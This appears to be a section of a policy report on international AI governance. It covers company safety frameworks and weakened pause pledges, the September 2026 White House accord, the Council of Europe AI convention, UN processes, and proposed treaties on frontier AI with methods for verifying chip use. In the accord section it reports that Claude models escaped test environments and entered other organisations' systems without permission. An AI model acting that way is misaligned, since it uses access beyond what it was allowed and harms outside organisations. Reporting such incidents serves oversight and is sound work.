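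| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Banks, for example, already appoint risk officers and commission internal audits. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. For risk analysis, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some necessary methods may not exist yet for AI, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

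The results depend on the choice of ideal. The criteria follow a scheme that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, proposed with others earlier in 2025. Someone who doubts that AI development resembles running a nuclear plant would choose different criteria and might give higher marks. The study also records only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

Its findings about vague wording depend less on that ideal. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. If a company promises to pause when appropriate and then carries on, it can reply that a pause was not appropriate, and nobody could show whether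 it had kept its promise.

### The weakened promises to pause

The most recent broad assessment is the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public material and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

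Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. No company scored above C- on "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

These grades warrant some caution. The reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. But critics can check one of its main findings by comparing versions of the companies' written policies.

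According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required it to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the changes to its pause commitments in version 3.0. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

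A serious argument for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and the world still gets the dangerous model. But if every leading company adopts the condition, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their rules. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead to "collective weakening of standards over time". They also found that some companies had revised commitments without logging or justifying the changes. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

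The condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed. They make no exception for what rivals do, but they let each company set its own thresholds, so a company could raise a threshold and claim to have kept its promise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the index's reviewers, takes a harsher view. He says companies now plan to release new systems even if it is "demonstrably unsafe to do so".

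Companies do still hold models back. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The halt shows that a company can put safety ahead of a launch without a legal order, but not that OpenAI would do the same if the delay meant losing the lead, which is the situation the weakened pledges concern.

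### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Neither scoring study estimates how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues assessed only companies that had signed, and counted anything relevant that a company had published, including practices it might have adopted for commercial reasons. The pledges could therefore have had a large effect on OpenAI, which scored 83%, or no effect.

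The 2026 index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that did not. Alibaba Cloud did not sign, yet it ranked above two signatories, xAI and Mistral. The institute attributes Alibaba's rating largely to China's regulatory environment, not to the company's own leadership. The comparison gives no sign that signatories are more careful than other companies, but it involves only a few companies, and the reviewers were judging much more than the Seoul promises.

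Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached, so some of the improvement since 2024 may be a response to legislation.

Company leaders defend voluntary commitments as a practical first step. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the latest round as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that innovation and safety do not conflict. Wang and colleagues also see advantages in the voluntary approach, because companies can try different ways of meeting a goal without making legal risk their main concern, and one set of promises can apply in countries with very different laws. Those advantages do not depend on secrecy, and Wang and colleagues argue that companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

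### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six company leaders and President Donald Trump signed a new set of promises at the White House, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang.

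Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
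3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The language about hacking followed disclosures by three AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. All three had promised in 2023 to test their models for hacking abilities. Testing did not prevent these incidents, which began during the tests. Other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, so this evidence does not show that the three companies are less safe.

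*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg conceived the accord and circulated the draft. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Huang gathered support among the other executives, and administration officials helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord, although their leaders attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it.

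The accord has no penalties, and it originally had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he expected the companies to be "policing each other", since their businesses would suffer if something went wrong. That would require companies to see one another's failures. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but under the four points the auditors' findings go to each company's own board, not to its rivals. Trump also named agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, including the FBI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers and so might be able to act on a false public promise.

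In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one with important questions unanswered. Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that he doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its four points into law.

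A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now oversees the follow-up. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, runs a working group on the accord with the National Cyber Director. Another member is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other failures. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

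AI companies first agreed to deadlines in early December. By 31 December 2026, each signatory is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that any consequences for missing them are unknown (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The promises remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

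That same week, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements that grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The signatories promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They are also much harder to check than a promise to hire an auditor by a given date.

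The White House deadlines would require more change at some companies than at others. The Associated Press noted that the signatories were already doing some of what the accord contains, or had promised to. Anthropic's framework already included commitments to third-party audits when the Future of Life Institute examined it in June. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so creating one would be a clear change. It also urged Meta to set up audits of its safety framework. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of senior executives, and it wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to override the company's safety advisory group. A board committee might address the problems at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but only if it can stop a release.

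A company can meet the December audit deadline by signing a contract. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

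## What have governments agreed about AI so far?

Governments have written one treaty that sets general rules for AI, and it is not yet in force. They have created a United Nations (UN) forum that discusses AI governance but cannot make rules. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether those rules would be legally binding. Most of their other agreements on AI are declarations.

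| Agreement | Who has joined | Legal status | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Two of the five ratifications it needs |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | UN General Assembly | Not binding | Review due in May 2027 |
| UN resolution on AI, 2025 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | Sets up two bodies; places no duties on developers | One Global Dialogue held, one to come |
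| Rules on autonomous weapons | States in the UN weapons talks | Undecided | Two years allowed for drafting |
| Pax Silica declaration, 2025 | 24 signatories, led by the US | Not binding | Second summit held in June 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 countries, led by China | Agreement to found an organisation | Headquarters planned for Shanghai |

### The Council of Europe convention

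The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations, but China did not. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 civil society and industry representatives took part as observers.

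Each party to the treaty must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. The measures must cover privacy, equality, transparency, accountability and reliability. Because a state may "maintain" measures, its existing laws are sometimes enough to comply. The drafters wanted governments to apply existing human rights to AI and did not intend to create new ones.

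Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit, and the system wrongly rejects a family's claim. The state must ensure that the city documents the system, that the family can learn enough to contest the decision, and that they can complain to an authority with power over the matter. If the family dealt with a chatbot, the state should also ensure, where appropriate, that they knew they were not talking to a person.

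Governments must also have measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI, including tests before a system's first use "where appropriate". They must assess whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium, but the convention does not oblige them to impose one. The drafters chose general wording so that countries with different legal systems could apply it as circumstances changed, but it also allows two governments to do very different things and both comply.

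### Companies, research and national security

A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a firm that runs a city's benefits system. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's main principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. According to the explanatory report, these other measures may be voluntary.

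Governments have already made different choices under the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and duties to companies, and Ukraine that it would take other measures, which it did not specify. The EU will rely on its AI Act, a binding law that it passed in 2024. The declarations are in the Dutch government's treaty database, under the convention's title.

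The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as the advocacy group CAIDP reports in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The drafters replied, in effect, that states that start with other measures should develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves, but the convention sets no deadline for this.

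The choice would greatly affect the biological weapons test described earlier. A government that made Norway's choice would need risk-management rules that applied to the developer, although it could still argue that a test before release was not "appropriate". A government that made Ukraine's choice could try to rely on a voluntary pledge such as the White House accord of September 2026. The company could then break its pledge without breaking any law, even though the treaty bound the state.

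The convention does not cover research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most work on an unreleased frontier model would therefore be exempt. The exception for testing might apply if a model broke into another organisation's computers during a test, as Anthropic's models did. The drafters expect a released system to comply in principle, including in its design.

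The national security exemption is broader. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a spy agency or a private contractor carries them out. Those activities must still comply with other international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

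The national security exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so the same system can be covered in one use and exempt in another. The convention normally applies when border police use face recognition to check travellers' identities, but a government can claim the exemption when an intelligence service uses the same software to track suspected foreign agents. Ordinary police work is covered unless national security is at stake, and the convention gives no international body the power to overrule a government that says it is.

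### Enforcement and entry into force

Each party to the convention must set up independent domestic oversight with enough powers and expertise to do the job. It must also report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The conference can make recommendations. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the convention does not provide for fines or international inspections. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

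None of these duties applies yet, because the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list from the Council of Europe's treaty office, records ratifications by the EU on 15 May 2026 and by Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October. It shows no further ratification in November.

The EU counts towards the five ratifications required but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council, because it is not a member. Three more signatories therefore have to ratify, including at least two members. The convention would then enter into force after at least three months. Even if all three had ratified on 5 December 2026, it would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027.

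The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed the convention but not ratified it. American ratification would matter most for frontier AI, since most of the leading developers are American. China cannot sign because it took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if invited with the consent of every party.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

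The UN process includes far more countries but commits them to less. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments agreed to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, whose work an earlier section describes.

They settled the details in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. No government insisted on a vote, but that does not mean they all supported the plan equally. Less than six months later, the United States voted against the panel's membership. Negotiators had also narrowed the subject of both bodies to the "non-military domain" in a July draft, the United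 Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. The range of countries was the Dialogue's main achievement, since many of them belong to neither the network of safety institutes nor the G7.

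The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no binding decision. They found "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
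- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, need attention throughout a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring them together.

A government could accept all four points without changing a law or a budget. In January, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had called for an "action-orientated" process in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Several participants in a late July discussion nevertheless saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, later summarised the discussion in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

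The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If the UN process followed its member states' priorities, it would spend more effort on widening access to AI than on restraining the most capable models.

The Dialogue's future is uncertain because its mandate covers only one more meeting, whereas the scientific panel has a three-year term. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the meeting for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. It coincides with a high-level review of the Compact, when governments could extend the Dialogue, change it or let it lapse.

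### Rules for autonomous weapons

The convention excludes defence, and the UN Dialogue was designed for civilian AI. Governments separately discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They do so mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. States began these talks in 2013, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Code and Conflict*. By 2021 they still could not agree to negotiate a treaty, the Cyprus Mail reported in *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

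Pressure for binding rules grew as armies began to use autonomous weapons. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a legally binding agreement. They noted that even arms manufacturers wanted clearer law, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

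Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries agreed on 5 September on a text that defines these weapons. A definition is a necessary first step, because the rules would not cover any weapon outside it. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, calls the experts' final report "significantly watered down", but it also counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

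Governments agreed at a conference in Geneva on 21 November to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). They gave experts two years to draw up a text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both opposed a legally binding agreement.

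Leaving the legal status open kept both countries in the talks. States in this forum decide by consensus, so either one could have blocked a mandate to write a treaty. The same rule will apply when the experts present their text. A government that opposes binding law can then accept strong wording in a declaration or demand weak wording in a treaty. Even if the experts finish on time, in late 2028, states would have to adopt and ratify a treaty before it bound any of them.

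### What the major powers want

The United States prefers voluntary arrangements and agreements among chosen partners. It sent officials below ministerial rank to the Geneva Dialogue, where Katie Strickland, a White House science policy adviser, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

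The US government's main project abroad is Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Ten partners, including the EU, joined at its June summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Tanner and colleagues report that several people at the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica offers without a public plan, and that many of its signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models.

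China presents itself as the champion of multilateral cooperation and of wider access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. They thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than by diplomacy.

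Chinese academics discuss risks as well as access. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, a commentary from a university research centre in Beijing, lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological misuse among the risks no country can manage alone. Experts at the Brookings discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

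The EU is the major power most willing to use binding law. Besides ratifying the convention, it has its own AI Act, which applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. In Geneva its representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months.

Many developing countries want the means to build and use AI before they discuss limits on it. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its statement to the *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (South Centre, 2026) for financing and measurable progress on commitments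 states have already made. A treaty that only restricted frontier models would offer these governments little of that, although they would also benefit if it prevented a disaster.

Countries can work with both camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and its president attended China's AI conference in Shanghai the following month. The American and Chinese governments both joined a consensus statement by G20 innovation ministers on 2 September, which supports pro-innovation policy and workforce development. The statement shows that the two governments can agree on a text about AI when it places no limits on either of them.

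Direct talks between the United States and China have not yet produced a public agreement on frontier AI. Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) reported that the leaders gave AI little attention. Both accounts could be true, since officials can discuss a subject their leaders barely mention, but neither identifies a verifiable commitment.

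The experts at the Brookings discussion expected little from the UN without American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems. They suggested starting with responses to incidents involving open-weight models, or with reports of AI risks that could spread through the financial system. Both are narrower than a general treaty, and each country has its own reasons to want them.

### Compliance, behaviour and impact

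Governments have kept their procedural promises at the UN. In September 2024 they agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue, and both were operating within two years. Compliance with the convention cannot be measured until it enters into force.

There is little sign that the convention has changed behaviour. The EU passed the AI Act before the convention opened for signature and now plans to implement the convention through that Act. Companies in Europe would therefore face much the same rules without the convention. Ratifying it in May also did not stop the EU from delaying part of the Act that summer, though the delay could not breach the convention because it was not in force.

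Bosnia and Herzegovina may be a better test, because the AI Act does not apply there. If it passes new AI legislation after the convention takes effect, the convention could be one reason. But the country is also a candidate for EU membership and has to bring its laws into line with the EU's, so it might have passed similar legislation anyway.

Evidence of impact is weaker still. States have continued to develop autonomous weapons during the talks, and Human Rights Watch cites growing reports that armies already use them in battle. No global agreement between governments requires companies to test frontier models for biological dangers or to withhold models that fail. Treaties that would require this have only been proposed. If the convention enters into force in 2027, its first parties will have until 2029 to report on what they have done.

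## What would a treaty on frontier AI contain, and could compliance be checked?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several treaties that would limit frontier AI. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies. The stricter plans depend on inspecting AI chips because only a few factories can make them, whereas anyone can copy software. With existing methods, inspectors could watch the large data centres that a government declares, but they could not yet be sure that it had no hidden ones.

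### Four proposals, from mildest to strictest

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which reached the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things that AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons. They wanted robust enforcement but left its design to negotiators. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026. A red line needs a measurable test before anyone can enforce it. A ban on models that help people make biological weapons, for example, would work only if states agreed how much help is too much.

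A second group of proposals would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for a similar body for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency that would write safeguard standards, share access to AI and inspect data centres. It would begin with trial inspections at the largest sites, where inspectors would pick chips at random and check the remote monitoring for tampering.

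Several of the IAEA's tools have rough equivalents for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accounting, and power monitoring to environmental sampling. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it.

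*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would apply to models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and the company's internal governance and protection against theft. An international network of safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable, a power the existing network does not have.

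The conditional treaty would need better tests than the institutes now have. Scholefield and colleagues accept that current evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. A randomised trial comparing non-experts who have the model's help with those who do not would give stronger evidence.

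The strictest of the four comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, possibly for decades. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

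- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations is forbidden.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10²³ operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

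Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which the United States and China would form the first governing council and try to bring in every other country. States that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. A violator would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its AI hardware. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

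| Proposal | Main obligation | What triggers it | Who must join | Who inspects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Prevent a few acts or uses | The forbidden act or use | All states | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators |
| IAEA-style agency | Accept common safeguards | Size of the data centre | States with the largest data centres | The agency | In one version, loss of trade in AI products |
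| Conditional treaty | Submit to audits and pause if told to | Training compute, then the audit's findings | In practice, states with frontier developers | Network of safety institutes | An order to pause |
| MIRI draft | Stop large-scale training and some research | 10²⁴ operations; more than 16 H100s | US and China first, then all states | A joint technical body, the US and China | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |

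Even the plans that would ban the largest training runs differ on where the ban should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four such plans. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so MIRI chose a limit slightly below the compute used to train strong models of mid-2025.

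### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors would start with the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few sites could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think present methods are good enough for this, and states could halt production at any factory that refused inspection. China's growing chip industry would need inspectors too.

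Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of the rest but leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's public map of data centres, which includes only large sites, covers 15% of the total.

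Under MIRI's draft, each state would have 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A state that meant to cheat would leave its secret site off the register, so other states would have to search for it.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What could give it away |
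|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large power supply; difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellite images work well for finding data centres with about 10,000 chips or more. One program that searches such images missed four sites in its test sample, all below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The study also tested ordinary data centres, not ones that a government had disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively concealed a site, other states could not rule out that it had one with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

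### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can use familiar methods to monitor it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible within two years. Cameras inside would show whether anyone added, removed or altered chips. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, MIRI's draft would require the operator to switch them off.

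The draft allows "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have its own intelligence and could treat a veto as a sign of guilt.

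Cameras cannot show whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check this without exposing the developer's secrets. The developer would declare its code, its data and the models it has trained. Inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on a separate, secured computer to see whether they get the same result. They would also use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the whole data centre has done. If the declared jobs accounted for only 70% of the total, the developer would have to explain the other 30%.

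Devices on the cables between chips could also help check compliance by recording the data that passes through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this when neither side trusts the other's processors. The method would help only at known data centres, because it does not cover finding undeclared chips. The chips could also keep secure logs of their own activity.

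None of these technical checks is ready to withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. A state might write code and data that pass a partial rerun while concealing other work. Power readings are hard to interpret when a data centre mixes old and new chips. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, allow two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist a state cheating in secret. In the meantime, slow cables between chips could block large-scale training, at least with the methods of 2025, while letting existing models run.

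Checks that rely on people need less preparation. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as examples. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to notice if many of them left to join a secret project. However, a small, loyal team at a military base would be much harder to expose.

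### How many chips would a secret project need?

The number of chips needed to pass a training limit is the limit divided by the work one chip can do in the time available:

chips = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × time)

A project would need 129 H100 chips to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in six months, assuming it gets half of the chips' peak speed in practice. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, the draft's standard, so at half speed one chip completes about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in six months. The project would need 257 chips to finish in three months, or 65 to finish in a year. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve these numbers.

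At MIRI's 2025 price, 129 chips would cost about $4 million, and they would need little more space and power than the container-sized site in the table. Satellites would be unlikely to find them. A project would need about 128,000 chips and roughly 130 megawatts to pass a limit of 10²⁷ operations in the same six months, which would be difficult to hide. A stricter limit stops more of the dangerous training but is much harder to check.

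Passing the lower limit would not immediately produce a frontier model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model, which anyone could already download in 2025. A secret model trained just over the limit with the same methods would probably be weaker than V3. The violation would become more serious as training methods improved.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

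Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the secret project could match the original 10²⁴ model with far fewer chips:

| Years after the treaty sets its limit | Operations needed for the same capability | H100s needed for six months |
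|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 129 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 43 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 5 |

After two years, the project would need fewer than the 16 chips that a state has to register, so no register would list its hardware. It would still break the treaty if it did not report the training. After a little over four years, the training would take fewer than 10²² operations, and the developer would no longer have to report it.

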